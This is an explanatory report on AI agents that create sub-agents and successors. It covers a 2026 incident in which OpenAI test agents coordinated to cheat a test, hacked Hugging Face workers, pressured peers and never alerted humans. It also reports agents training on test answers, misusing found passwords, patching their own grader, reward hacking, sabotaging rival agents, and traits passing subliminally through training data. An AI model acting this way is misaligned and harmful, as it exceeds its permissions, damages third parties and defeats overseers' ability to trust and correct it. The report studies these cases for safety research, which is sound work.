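In July 2026, about 700 of OpenAI's agents took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, the agents were taking a test of how well they could exploit flaws in software. OpenAI's researchers had launched tens of thousands of them, each meant to work alone in a sealed-off computing environment, and had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full ability. The agents that later became coordinators did not create the agents they recruited, which were already running.

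Some of the 898 tasks were probably impossible, as 198 of them have never been solved by any model in OpenAI's own tests. Agents that got stuck looked for ways to cheat, and on 8 July some of them found that they could leave each other messages in a shared software service. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes what followed. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, sent two of its staff and a researcher from Redwood Research to work at OpenAI for six days.

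By 13 July, about 1,200 agents had posted more than 70,000 messages and files. They gave out assignments, set up mailboxes and agreed on words such as "HOLD" and "VETO" to avoid interfering with each other's work. One coordinator sent about a tenth of all assignments during its active periods.

The agents soon worked out how to produce the correct answers to their tasks. But they believed that a scorer would read their records and reject any answer obtained by cheating, so they wanted to learn how it worked. Many hoped to find clues at Hugging Face. Between 11 and 13 July, agents ran their own commands on 41 of the company's production workers, the systems that process users' datasets, and downloaded four private code repositories. As METR understands it, OpenAI had never set up such a scorer, so the agents could have got full marks by handing in the answers they already had.

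Other agents influenced many of them. METR looked at 533 agents that had been active on the message board for at least four hours before the attack, and over 90% of them joined in. They often recognised that the attack was outside their task. One wrote in its reasoning, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Some gave up their own tasks to help the others. Recruiters looked for agents with little computing budget left and pressed them to run experiments that would probably ruin their own chances of success. One agent hesitated because it still had most of its budget, but agreed after others told it to "sacrifice" itself.

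Group pressure occasionally prevented harm. One agent had found a way to send email and asked the board whether it should write to a real researcher for access to a private dataset. Another agent vetoed this as manipulation of an outsider, and the first agent dropped the idea.

No agent alerted a human. METR searched about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' actions and written reasoning and found only three to six cases in which an agent considered doing so. One noticed exposed passwords but concluded that reporting them was not its task, much as the narrow specialists in Shen and colleagues' teams left ethics to others.

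The clearest case of agents creating agents came in the later investigation. METR had too much material to read, so it used GPT-5.6 Sol agents to analyse it, and these often managed large trees of their own sub-agents. The agents made mistakes that METR didn't notice for some time, and they tended to adopt the point of view of whichever agent they were reading about. In one analysis, they didn't make clear that an agent had disguised malicious code as a routine test.

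About 5% of the attackers also ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, and the rest ran on an unreleased research model. Some of the agents being checked therefore had the same weights as their checkers, which is when shared blind spots are most likely. METR saw no sign that its analysis agents lied, but it couldn't rule this out. The counts of messages and agents are fairly reliable because METR had the message files, but its findings about the agents' motives depend much more on the analysis agents' judgment.

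### Group effects and simpler explanations

Much of this could have happened without any influence between agents. OpenAI found that training had sometimes rewarded the model behind most of the attack for cheating, and that the model's attempts to get into off-limits systems became more common during one training run. In May, an agent in training had already used someone else's exposed Hugging Face credential to look for a missing file, and OpenAI did not mention any help from other agents in its account.

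The test was also badly designed. It gave persistent agents very large budgets to work on tasks they couldn't solve, with few instructions about staying within bounds. In preliminary experiments after the incident, OpenAI added the instructions and software it uses in its products, and the model's tendency to break into infrastructure fell by a factor of more than 100. OpenAI was testing its own safeguards, but an effect that large suggests the set-up mattered a great deal.

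People also missed chances to stop it. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI failed to act on several warnings. On 27 June, a security alert led staff to the agents' improvised messages, but on-call staff advised that the test could continue. On 5 July, staff found that agents had taken control of the shared software service. The staff wiped the service, made repairs and resumed testing two days later.

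Anderson argues that these explanations leave out the possibility that a group can be unsafe even if its members are safe. The strongest evidence for this concerns ability. Agents used discoveries that others had posted, and METR believes that together they achieved things a single agent probably could not have, even with much more time.

The evidence that the group made its members more willing to do harm is weaker. Anderson acknowledges that agents were unlikely to find the message board unless they were already looking for ways to cheat, so they may have needed little persuasion. METR's analysis of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour is consistent with this. Of these, 97 wanted information about the scorer, while only 25 were following a direct assignment and 21 mentioned helping the others, though an agent could have several reasons. A better test would give the same agents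 the same tasks with and without a message board. Shen and colleagues came closest to this, and found a large group effect for some models and none for others.

Anderson also warns that copies of a model can go wrong together. The attack fits this, since about 95% of the agents ran on one model. But identical agents can also go wrong together without influencing each other, because each may cheat when faced with the same broken test. Limiting messages between agents stops bad ideas from spreading but doesn't fix a flaw that every copy already has. In either case, Anderson is right that a company arguing its model is safe could not have ruled out this attack with evidence that the model had no secret long-term goal, because the agents were only trying to pass a test.

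His prediction that rogue groups will tend to have ambitious goals has the least support. He reasons that an agent with a bigger goal needs more help and so will recruit more, but he acknowledges that the Hugging Face agents never went beyond trying to pass their test. He also expects that shutting groups down will leave the most persistent ones, noting that agents rebuilt the message board after OpenAI had wiped it. Training is a simpler explanation that doesn't require any group to have survived, since OpenAI says the model had been trained during a period when agents were using such a board.

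Anderson's last lesson is the most relevant to created agents. OpenAI trains its models to start sub-agents and exchange information with them through an official tool. It believes this training taught the models that working with other agents is useful, and that they then did so even where nobody had provided the tool. A sub-agent has to accept assignments from its parent, but the same habit can lead it to accept them from any agent. METR thinks the agents may have mistaken messages on the board for genuine instructions.

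*When AI Agents Clash* describes an Anthropic experiment in which researchers put three Claude agents into one software project with incompatible instructions and didn't tell them about each other. According to Anderson, the instructions were as ordinary as converting the code to different programming languages, yet the agents often tried to shut each other down, and some used self-replicating malware. Training agents to resist each other has its own dangers. When Anthropic trained Claude to withstand hostile agents, it lied, threatened rivals and formed illegal cartels in a simulated business competition. Anthropic blamed the combination of this training and some business-specific training, and the behaviour disappeared when it left both out.

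A parent agent can reduce both risks by telling each sub-agent in its brief who else is working on the project, which agents may give it orders, and whom to contact if something looks wrong. In the Hugging Face incident, at least two of the agents that thought about raising the alarm wrote that they had no way to do it.

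## How AI systems build lasting successors and what they pass on

Flaws in a successor can pass to later versions, unlike flaws in a sub-agent, which usually end with its job. Agents build successors mainly by rewriting the scaffold around a model or by training the model's weights. Rewriting a scaffold usually takes fewer resources because it only means editing code and instructions.

### The Darwin Gödel Machine

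The university's research agent spent a summer revising its own instructions. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes a system in which coding agents repeatedly revise themselves. The system's name comes from Jürgen Schmidhuber's idea of a "Gödel machine", a program that rewrites its own code only after proving that the change will help. Nobody can prove this for most changes to real software, so Zhang and colleagues test each change instead.

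The system starts with one simple agent, a language model with a tool for running commands and a tool for editing files. It then repeats four steps:

1. Choose a parent. The system keeps an archive of every working agent so far and picks one to modify. A high score makes an agent more likely to be the parent, while having many children already makes it less likely. No agent's chance ever falls to zero.
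2. Propose a change. The parent reads the logs of its own attempts at a coding test and suggests one new feature.
3. Make the change. The parent gets its own suggestion back as an ordinary programming task and carries it out on its own code, which produces a new agent.
4. Test and archive. The new agent tries ten coding tasks. If it can no longer edit code, the system discards it. Otherwise it joins the archive, and the more promising it looks, the more tasks it gets.

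The first agent solved 20.0% of the tasks on SWE-bench, a test of fixing real bugs in open-source software. After 80 rounds, which took about two weeks, the best agent solved 50.0%. In a separate run on Polyglot, which covers several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The weights never changed in either run, so all the improvement came from the scaffold.

The agents mostly made changes that a human engineer might have made. The first agent could only view or replace a whole file, but its descendants could view selected lines and replace a single phrase. They could also attempt a task several times and have a model pick the best attempt.

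Zhang and colleagues also ran two reduced versions of the system. In one, the original agent, rather than the improved ones, made every change. This version made progress early on and then slowed down. The other had no archive and always modified the latest working agent, so one bad change made later progress harder. Bad changes did less harm in the full system. In the line leading to its best SWE-bench agent, the agents from rounds 4 and 56 scored lower than their parents, and a system that kept only the top scorer would have abandoned that line.

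The system developed the improved scaffold using Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but it also worked with other models. Compared with the original scaffold, it raised the share of the SWE-bench tasks solved from 19.0% to 59.5% with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and from 23.0% to 33.0% with OpenAI's o3-mini. A successor can therefore inherit a scaffold from an ancestor that ran on different weights, though how much it benefits depends on the model.

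A score of 50% on SWE-bench is no longer impressive. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, reports that models now score close to 100% on it. The more lasting result is that agents more than doubled their own score without new training.

The Darwin Gödel Machine can't change how it chooses parents or manages the archive. It also depends on the assumption that agents get better at modifying themselves as they get better at coding. This is reasonable for coding agents, because modifying an agent is a coding task. The assumption would be much weaker for the university's research agent, which could become excellent at reviewing medical papers without getting better at rewriting software.

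Later systems relax some of these limits. An agent's own score can be a poor predictor of how well its descendants will do. Agent A might score 45% but have such tangled code that most changes break it, while agent B scores 40% and has descendants that reach 55%. The Huxley-Gödel Machine, covered in the survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), therefore judges an agent partly by its descendants. Another system, Hyperagents, lets agents edit the procedure that produces the modifications, according to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026).

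### AIDE²

Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues at Weco AI, a company that develops agents to do AI research, applied the same idea to such agents in *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (2026). Their system, AIDE², has two loops. In the inner loop, a research agent works on tasks such as training a model to make better predictions. In the outer loop, a second agent rewrites the research agent's code.

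The research agent can see a public score while it works on a task. When its budget runs out, it hands in one solution, and the system scores that solution on private data. The agent's grade is its average private score over all T tasks:

g(a) = (1/T) × Σₜ private score on task t

AIDE² keeps a rewrite only if its grade beats the best so far. An agent that merely fits its solutions to the public test will do badly on the private data. Every version gets the same budget, so an agent can't get a higher grade by spending more.

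In the eight-day main run, the outer agent proposed 99 rewrites and AIDE² accepted seven. The best grade rose from 0.703 to 0.778, above the 0.749 scored by a research agent that Weco's engineers had developed over two years. AIDE² accepted two and four rewrites in two further runs, so it can repeat the process, but most proposals don't help.

The last accepted version, AIDE₈₅, switches among five search strategies, from conservative changes to aggressive rewrites, whereas the original always tried to improve its best solution so far. Every fifth step, AIDE₈₅ tries a different strategy on the best solution. Its prompts also include a short summary of its attempts instead of the full history the original used, which made them about 7 times shorter on one set of tasks and about 50 times shorter on two others. Shorter prompts cost less, so the same budget can pay for more attempts.

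AIDE₈₅ also inherited code that appears to do nothing. An earlier rewrite had added a rule against choosing a solution that scored well by luck, but when Srikanth and colleagues replayed the rule, they found it had never changed a choice. They describe the discovered agents as complex and hard to interpret. It is unclear which parts improve performance, and an engineer would have the same difficulty identifying a harmful part to remove.

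One rewrite changed the grading. On one task, a single failed test case made the private scoring program crash on every case, and AIDE₈₅ included a patch to prevent this. Srikanth and colleagues point out that the system fixed the fault rather than exploiting it. But the fix may have raised AIDE₈₅'s grade without making it a better researcher, and an agent that can fix its own grading could presumably also distort it.

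Tests on outside tasks are therefore more convincing. AIDE₈₅ matched or beat Weco's human-built agent on all four that Srikanth and colleagues tried. Some of the largest gains came in weather forecasting, which was unlike any of the selection tasks, but that result comes from one task with three runs. An earlier version, AIDE₄₇, did better than AIDE₈₅ on two of the four.

Srikanth and colleagues also looked for reward hacking, which means getting a high score without achieving what the score is supposed to measure. The agents wrote faster versions of small programs that run on graphics chips, and the researchers tested whether these were still faster in real training runs. The original agent's work counted as reward hacking in 55% of 38 cases (about 21), AIDE₈₅'s in 32% (about 12) and the human-built agent's in 39% (about 15). The drop from the original agent to AIDE₈₅ is encouraging, but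 AIDE₈₅ had only about three fewer cases than the human-built agent.

These results depend on a grade that roughly measured the right thing. In a mathematical model of agents that direct their own evolution, Lo and Zhao prove that when the target is wrong, more searching only produces the wrong behaviour sooner.

It is also debatable how recursive this self-improvement was, because the human-built agent, not the improved agents, did all the rewriting in the main run. Srikanth and colleagues separately compared AIDE₄₇ with the human-built agent at running the outer loop, giving each three runs of 50 steps. The final grades averaged 0.780 for AIDE₄₇ and 0.782 for the human-built agent. AIDE₄₇ got near its final level in about 20 steps, compared with 40 for the human-built agent, but the runs varied too much to show that it was faster. AIDE² therefore shows that an automated loop can produce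 better research agents, but leaves open whether those agents are better at running the loop.

### Agents that train models

An agent has to train a model to create a successor with different weights. Training one from scratch takes enormous amounts of data and computing power, so most tests give agents the smaller job of post-training, which turns a base model into a useful assistant. A base model has learned to continue text but often can't follow instructions or answer in the requested format.

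In *PostTrainBench*, Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) gave agents a small base model, a test on which to improve its score, internet access, and ten hours on one high-end graphics chip, but no training data or starter code. The study used four base models and seven tests, which covered subjects such as mathematics, coding and health advice.

In one run, Claude Opus 4.5 had to teach Google's Gemma-3-4B to write short Python functions. The base model solved none of the 20 sample problems. Claude searched the web for training data, wrote a filter to remove examples that might overlap with the test, and started training on about 203,000 examples. After nearly six hours, the job hit a time limit with training 38% complete. Claude cut the data to 20,000 examples, fixed a missing file, and got a model that solved 28.7% of the problems. It used its remaining time for another round with 30,000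 examples and reached 37.3%. The calls to Claude cost $4.62.

For a human baseline, Rank and colleagues used the official versions of the same models, which teams of engineers had post-trained. These are the average scores from March 2026:

| Model | Average score |
|---|---|
| Base model | 7.5% |
| Base model, shown a few worked examples | 18.1% |
| Trained by the best agent, Claude Opus 4.6 | 23.2% |
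| Official version | 51.1% |

The average gives more weight to tests on which the official training had gained less, so competition mathematics counts about three times as much as calling software functions correctly. The agent's result looks less impressive beside the second row, where a few worked examples in the prompt, with no training, gained more than 10 points over the base model. The best agent's training scored only about 5 points higher than that.

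Agents did much better when the target was narrow. One trained Gemma-3-4B to call functions correctly 89% of the time, compared with 67% for Google's official version. The agent had the advantage of working on a single skill, whereas Google had built a general assistant. But the agent had only ten hours, and official post-training can take thousands of hours of chip time. A human engineer with the same time limit and narrow goal would be a better baseline.

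Agents have since improved. *TrainExplorer* (2026), from November, reports results on one of the four base models, Qwen3-4B:

| Model | Average score |
|---|---|
| Base model | 4.5% |
| Trained by Claude Opus 4.8 | 30.8% |
| Trained by GPT-5.6 Sol | 36.5% |
| Official version | 44.8% |

GPT-5.6 Sol closed about 79% of the gap between the base model and the official version, while the best agent in March had closed about 36%. The two figures aren't strictly comparable because the March figure covers four base models. The model GPT-5.6 Sol trained beat the official version at calling functions, 93.5% to 84.0%, but scored far lower in creative writing, 13.6% to 49.2%. An agent can now train a good specialist in some fields, but it still has trouble where quality is harder to measure.

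Other researchers are trying to make agents better at this work. Some give the agent a more structured procedure for finding data and running experiments. *Training LLM Agents to Automate LLM Post-Training with RSI-Dojo* (2026) instead generates large numbers of post-training tasks, so that a model can learn to train other models through practice. If this works, the skill of making successors will be in the model's weights, and a later model could inherit it.

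### How far developers have gone

A company like Anthropic has to do far more than ten hours of post-training to produce a new model. In its June account, Anthropic says Claude now does much of this work but can't yet design and develop its own successor. The figures in the account are Anthropic's own, and Claude judged some of the results.

Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged in May 2026, up from the low single digits before February 2025. The typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Anthropic says the eightfold increase almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because it measures the quantity of code, not its quality.

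In a March survey, 130 members of Anthropic's research teams estimated how much more they produced with Claude Mythos Preview than they would without AI. The median estimate was about four times as much, though Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, an outside assessment of an earlier Anthropic report, cites research showing that people struggle to give well-calibrated answers to similar surveys. By August, Anthropic was saying that AI had made its research significantly faster but probably not yet twice as fast, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026).

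These two claims can both be true. Suppose AI makes half of a project four times faster, while the other half, such as waiting for training runs to finish, takes as long as before. The whole project then goes

1 / (0.5 + 0.5/4) = 1.6

times as fast.

Claude does best when someone else has set the goal. Anthropic regularly gives its models a program that trains a small AI model and asks them to make the program run faster. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made it about 3 times faster on average, and by April 2026 Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster. A skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times faster.

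In a more open-ended project, Anthropic studied whether a weak model can reliably supervise a stronger one, which matters if older models are to help train newer ones. It compared the weak model's performance with that of the strong model trained on correct answers, then measured how much of this gap closed when the weak model supervised the strong one instead. Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap in roughly a week. A group of Claude agents closed 97% after 800 hours of combined work, using about $18,000 of computing. The agents designed all the experiments, but people chose the problem and decided how to score it. The result didn't carry over cleanly to full-sized models.

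Claude's judgement about what to do next is harder to test. Anthropic collected 129 moments when a researcher working with Claude had taken an unhelpful detour, and asked various models what they would have done. A Claude model that could see how each session ended preferred Mythos Preview's suggestion to the researcher's choice 64% of the time, compared with 51% for the best model of November 2025. But the test only included moments when the researcher's choice could have been better, so this doesn't mean that Mythos Preview usually has better judgement than a researcher.

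People at Anthropic still decide which problems to work on, which results to trust and when to give up on an approach. In von Neumann's terms, Claude writes much of the description and does much of the building, while people remain the controller. One objection is that these decisions matter most. Anthropic replies that most progress comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it, which Claude does well. This reply is fair for steady improvements to existing methods but weaker for new methods, because most of the evidence comes from tasks whose goal somebody had already chosen.

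Human control could also weaken before agents take over the important decisions. If Claude writes code faster than people can read it, people have to rely on automated review. Anthropic already has Claude check proposed changes, and estimates that these checks would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its website. But when Claude reviews code that Claude wrote, both instances may overlook the same mistakes, like the university's three identical figure-checkers.

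In December 2025, OpenAI, too, described AI that builds itself as potentially dangerous if researchers don't share information about it, according to Axios' *Anthropic warns AI could soon help build its own successors* (2026).

### Traits hidden in training data

Engineers often use a method called distillation, in which a new model (the student) learns to imitate an older one (the teacher) by training on text the teacher has written. In 2025, Alex Cloud and colleagues found that a student can also pick up traits of the teacher that are unrelated to the text. They called this subliminal learning.

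Their basic experiment works as follows:

1. Tell a model that it loves owls and thinks about them all the time. This model is the teacher.
2. Have the teacher continue lists of random numbers.
3. Remove any answer that contains something other than numbers.
4. Take the original model, without the instruction about owls, and train it on the lists. This model is the student.
5. Ask the student to name its favourite animal.

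Cloud and colleagues instructed a teacher model to prefer owls, then trained a student model on number lists the teacher wrote. The student named owls more often than a model trained on lists from a teacher without that instruction. They also found the effect when the teacher wrote computer code or step-by-step reasoning, and when the trait was a tendency towards harmful behaviour.

The original subliminal learning experiments mainly used OpenAI's GPT-4.1, but OpenAI no longer offers the service used to train it. *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models* (van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría, 2026) repeated the work on models that anyone can download. It confirmed the effect for preferences about animals, then tested politicians and actors. The most striking result involved Donald Trump and Qwen2.5-7B, a model from the Chinese company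 Alibaba. A student trained on number lists from a teacher that favoured Trump named him in about 78% of its answers, compared with about 0.06% for a student trained on ordinary number lists.

The effect was not universal. After training on number lists from a teacher that favoured elephants, dogs or tigers, Qwen named that animal less often. The effect was smaller in Google's Gemma and almost absent in the French model Ministral. It was also generally weaker when the teacher wrote chess moves instead of numbers.

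Checking the data would probably not have revealed the bias. Van der Weijden and colleagues trained a simple classifier to tell a biased teacher's number lists from ordinary ones, and it scored 0.53 on a scale where 0.5 means guessing. A more powerful method might find a difference, but a person reading the lists would not notice one.

### Why it matters where the student starts

Subliminal learning works most consistently when the teacher and student come from the same model, as *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) notes.

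Let the student's starting weights be θ. Suppose training has given the teacher its trait by changing those weights slightly, to θ + Δ. For an input x, let J(x) stand for how sensitive the model's output is to each weight. The teacher's output then differs from the student's by about J(x)Δ. In gradient descent, the standard way of training such models, each step changes the weights in the direction that reduces this difference fastest. With a small step size η, the change in the student is

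η J(x)ᵀ J(x) Δ

To see whether this moves the student towards the teacher, multiply it by the teacher's own change, Δ:

Δᵀ × η J(x)ᵀ J(x) Δ = η |J(x)Δ|² ≥ 0

A square can't be negative, so a small enough step never takes the student further from the teacher overall, and usually brings it closer. This is true whether x is about owls or numbers.

For example, if a model has two weights, Δ = (1, 2), and the output for one number list has sensitivities of 3 and −1, then the teacher's output is higher than the student's by 3 × 1 − 1 × 2 = 1. With η = 0.1, the student's weights change by (0.3, −0.1). The second weight moves away from the teacher's, but the squared distance between the two models still falls from 5 to 0.7² + 2.1² = 4.9.

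If the student and teacher start from different weights, most of the difference between their outputs is unrelated to the trait, so reducing that difference no longer necessarily moves the student towards the trait.

The calculation doesn't guarantee that the student will love owls, because the student can get closer to the teacher in other ways. The calculation also doesn't directly cover a teacher that got its trait from an instruction, since that teacher's weights are the same as the student's.

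Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, offer an explanation for that case. When a language model processes text, it produces long lists of intermediate numbers called activations. An instruction to love cats shifts these activations in a fairly consistent direction. Blank and colleagues calculated the average shift, which they call a steering vector:

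v = average of (activations with the instruction − activations with a neutral instruction)

Researchers found that training gave the student a shift similar to the teacher's. When they added the teacher's vector to a model with no instruction about cats, that model's number lists still passed on the preference. When they kept the instruction but removed the vector, the lists passed on almost none of it. A model with the shift can predict the number lists more easily, so the student learns the shift along with the numbers.

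This also explains why some traits don't transfer. For raccoons, rabbits, giraffes and frogs, adding the vector to Qwen didn't make it prefer the animal, and neither did training on the teacher's lists. Different models also represent ideas differently. A vector from OLMo, another openly available model, made OLMo worse at predicting Qwen's number lists.

Blank and colleagues found that plain gradient descent, the method in the calculation above, didn't transfer the vector to the student, because very large updates to a few weights outweighed the small, steady push towards the teacher. Adam, a widely used method that adjusts the step size for each weight, did transfer it. The calculation therefore gives the direction of the push but not whether it will be strong enough to have an effect.

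### The limits of subliminal learning

How people train the student also matters. Most of these experiments used LoRA, which needs fewer computing resources because it leaves the original weights alone and trains a small add-on, whose "rank" setting determines how much it can learn. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, found that subliminal learning was weak at very low and very high ranks and strongest in between. It disappeared when they trained all the weights. Blank and colleagues also found it only with low-rank training.

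The student may show the trait only in contexts similar to those it was trained in. Nief and colleagues trained students on lists from a teacher with a preference for wolves, then asked the students for their favourite animal. They varied one sentence in the student's instructions, which said it was either Qwen, made by Alibaba, or ChatGPT, made by OpenAI. The table shows how often the students' answers mentioned wolves at one LoRA setting, compared with 8.9% before training.

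| | Asked as "Qwen" | Asked as "ChatGPT" |
|---|---|---|
| Trained as "Qwen" | 50.4% | 19.9% |
| Trained as "ChatGPT" | 0.7% | 95.7% |

Nief and colleagues conclude that subliminal learning is a fragile way to pass on behaviour. This is reassuring for developers who train all of a model's weights, but less so for the many people who use LoRA because it is cheap. Cloud and colleagues found strong effects through OpenAI's training service. These remain unexplained, and OpenAI hasn't published how the service works.

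Other recent experiments found that more can get through than a favourite animal:

- Students can pick up traits similar to the teacher's as well as the trait itself, according to *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026).
- In *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026), students trained only on numbers also changed how they represented images. In 53 of 56 students, unrelated images moved closer to the teacher's trait. This happened even if the teacher hated the trait, although students of teachers that hated owls or crimson rarely named them as favourites.
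- In *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a judge model passed on a trait by scoring the student's answers. The student never saw anything the judge had written. The trait transferred in some combinations of traits and models and not in others.

The result about judges is especially relevant to successors because an agent that helps to train a model may grade its answers as well as write its training data. If the university's research agent selects its best reviews to train new weights, and those weights start from the same model as the agent's, the two are as closely related as the teacher and student in these experiments. Subliminal learning is much less likely when the models come from different companies, as when Claude trained Gemma in PostTrainBench. A company that trains its next model from scratch also removes the shared starting point, even if the new model keeps the old one's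 name.

### Rules for agents that build successors

A developer can give an agent rules about how to shape a successor. PostTrainBench barred agents from training on the test questions, altering the test or submitting a different model. Some agents trained on the test questions anyway, or downloaded a finished model instead of training their own. Others found passwords for outside AI services and used them without permission to generate training data. Rank and colleagues therefore had another model check for forbidden training data and substituted models. They gave any run it flagged the untrained model's score.

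Controls that the agent can't edit are stronger than written rules. AIDE² had a fixed rule for accepting rewrites, and the Darwin Gödel Machine recorded every change so that people could trace it. Zhang and colleagues also suggest giving self-improving systems a part that they can't modify and that can stop the rest.

A rule against promoting its own preferences could discourage an agent from deliberately steering its successor, but it would do little about subliminal learning, in which traits pass on by accident. In Cloud and colleagues' experiments, teacher models could pass on a preference from earlier training without being instructed to express it. A safer approach is to have an unrelated model write the training data and grade the answers, although this gives up some of the benefit of learning from a good predecessor.

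Developers also need to test the successor with the instructions it will have in use. In the experiment with wolves, the second student mentioned wolves 0.7% of the time as "Qwen" but in nearly every answer as "ChatGPT", so a developer who tested it only as "Qwen" would have missed this behaviour.

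## Whether an agent can trust the successor it builds

Testing a successor covers only the situations somebody thought to try. The university's research agent could run its successor on a hundred old reviews, but the successor will work on questions nobody has asked yet. The successor may also be better at the job than the agent that built it, in which case the older agent can't check each decision by working out what it would have done itself.

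An agent that builds a more capable successor is in a similar position to a chess player facing a strong chess program. Nobody can predict all the program's moves, because anyone who could would play just as well. But it's easy to predict that the program will win. Researchers call this kind of reasoning about a more capable system Vingean reflection, after the novelist Vernor Vinge. In *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, Soares and Fallenstein include it among the problems of designing highly reliable agents.

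*Embedded Agency* (2019), by Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant, compares an agent that builds a successor to an employer who has to rely on an employee. Unlike an employer, the agent decides exactly what the successor will be like, but the successor may be much more intelligent than the agent. Demski and Garrabrant add that an agent's future self is just another part of its environment. An agent that merely keeps running until tomorrow therefore also relies on decisions it hasn't yet made.

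### Agents that act only on proof

In *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI*, Yudkowsky and Herreshoff (2013) used mathematical logic to study a simple version of the problem. They called an agent "tiling" if it would approve building agents very similar to itself, with similar goals, so that the design repeats like tiles on a floor.

Suppose the research agent, A, handles patient records and must never do anything that lets a record leave the university. A has a formal system, T, which is a fixed set of axioms and rules for deriving theorems. A takes an action only after it finds a proof in T that the action is safe. It now wants to build a successor, B, that follows the same rule on faster hardware. Building B is also an action, so A needs a proof that it is safe. The obvious argument is:

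1. B takes an action only if T proves that the action is safe. A can confirm this by reading B's code.
2. Whatever T proves is true.
3. Every action B takes will therefore be safe.

The argument doesn't refer to any particular action, so it would work even if B were far more capable than A. But A can't complete it, because step 2 can't be proved in T.

### Löb's theorem

Write □P for the statement "T proves P". For step 2, T would have to prove the following for every action b:

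□(b is safe) → b is safe

In 1955 the logician Martin Löb proved a theorem about statements of this form. It applies to any formal system that includes basic arithmetic:

If T proves □P → P, then T proves P.

By Löb's theorem, T can prove that its own proofs of P are reliable only if it already proves P. Let P be "emailing every record to a newspaper is safe". If T proves the seemingly harmless statement "if T proves P, then P is true", it also proves that emailing the records is safe. If A's system contained step 2 for every action, A could prove every action safe, and its rule would no longer prevent anything.

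The theorem's proof uses a sentence S that refers to itself. Logicians can construct S so that it is equivalent to "if T proves S, then P":

S ↔ (□S → P)

The proof also needs three facts about T. If T proves X, then T proves that it proves X. If T proves both X and "X implies Y", then T proves Y. The third fact is that T can prove the first two. Now suppose that T proves □P → P.

1. If T proves S, it also proves □S → P, because S is equivalent to that. It also proves □S, by the first fact. Together these give a proof of P. T can carry out this reasoning about itself, so it proves □S → □P.
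2. T proves □P → P by assumption, so it proves □S → P.
3. □S → P is equivalent to S, so T has proved S.
4. T therefore proves □S, by the first fact.
5. From steps 2 and 4, T proves P.

If P is a contradiction, the theorem becomes Gödel's famous result that a consistent system of this kind can't prove its own consistency.

An agent could approve its successor by proving in advance that each action the successor might take is safe. But then the agent would have to do all of the successor's thinking, and there would be little reason to build a successor.

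### The descending chain

The original system T, now written T₀, can be extended to a stronger system T₁ by adding axioms stating that whatever T₀ proves is true. An agent that uses T₁ can approve a successor that uses T₀, because step 2 is now an axiom. It can't approve a successor that uses T₁, because Löb's theorem applies to T₁ as well. That would require T₂, which extends T₁ in the same way, and so on.

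Each generation therefore has to use a weaker system than the last. Hibbard (2014), in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, describes a sequence of agents in which each can prove only part of what its predecessor could. If the university starts with an agent that uses T₁₀₀ and replaces the agent every week, the lineage reaches T₀ in under two years. The agent that uses T₀ can't use this argument to approve a successor.

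"Weaker" here only means that the system has fewer theorems. B might still be faster than A, have better data, and find proofs that A never would. But the lineage eventually loses its ability to approve new members. If continuing to run counts as building a successor, an agent would use up that ability just by running.

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff found technical ways to avoid the obstacle, but they thought these only partly solved the underlying puzzle.

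### Ways around the obstacle

An agent A can avoid having to trust its successor B by letting B reason about actions but not take them. If B gives A a complete proof that an action is safe, A can check it line by line, which is usually much quicker than finding it. A has then proved the result for itself and doesn't need to assume that B's proofs are sound. Weaver (2013), in *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness*, proposes using the second agent as a theorem-proving assistant in this way. For an agent that modifies itself, he suggests restricting which parts of its own code it may rewrite. Using B only as an assistant is slower than letting it act, because A has to approve every action, however fast B can work.

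In *Working through a small tiling result*, Payor (2025) has agent A prove that a safety proof in the formal system T will exist for each action of its successor B, rather than prove that the actions will be safe. A can do this from B's code. Someone still has to accept that T's proofs are reliable, but that can be the people who chose T, who already relied on it when they built A. Payor acknowledges that the idea is old.

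Other repairs work only in well-behaved environments. Fallenstein and Soares showed that certain proof-based agents can approve similar successors if they can prove some basic facts about their environment. *Tiling agents in causal graphs* (Soares, 2014) shows that this holds for some causal graphs, which are diagrams of what causes what. The research agent has no complete diagram of the university hospital, so it would have trouble proving even those basic facts.

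Another approach is to change the logic. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) argues that the logics of knowledge and belief commonly used in game theory and computer science become inconsistent when agents can form self-referential sentences. The paper proposes two replacements that avoid Löb's theorem while keeping a reasonable account of what an agent knows and believes.

Real computers can't search through infinitely many proofs, but limiting an agent to short proofs doesn't automatically remove the obstacle. A version of Löb's theorem also holds for programs with limited computing resources, as Critch (2016) proved in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*.

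Critch studied cooperation, where Löb's theorem is useful. Suppose two agents can read each other's code, and each cooperates if it can prove that the other will. Let P be "both cooperate". If T proves P, both agents find a proof and cooperate, which makes P true. This follows in T from the agents' code, so T proves □P → P. By Löb's theorem, T then proves P, and both agents cooperate. These agents make P true by acting on its proof, whereas in the case of A and B, a proof that emailing the records is safe doesn't make it safe.

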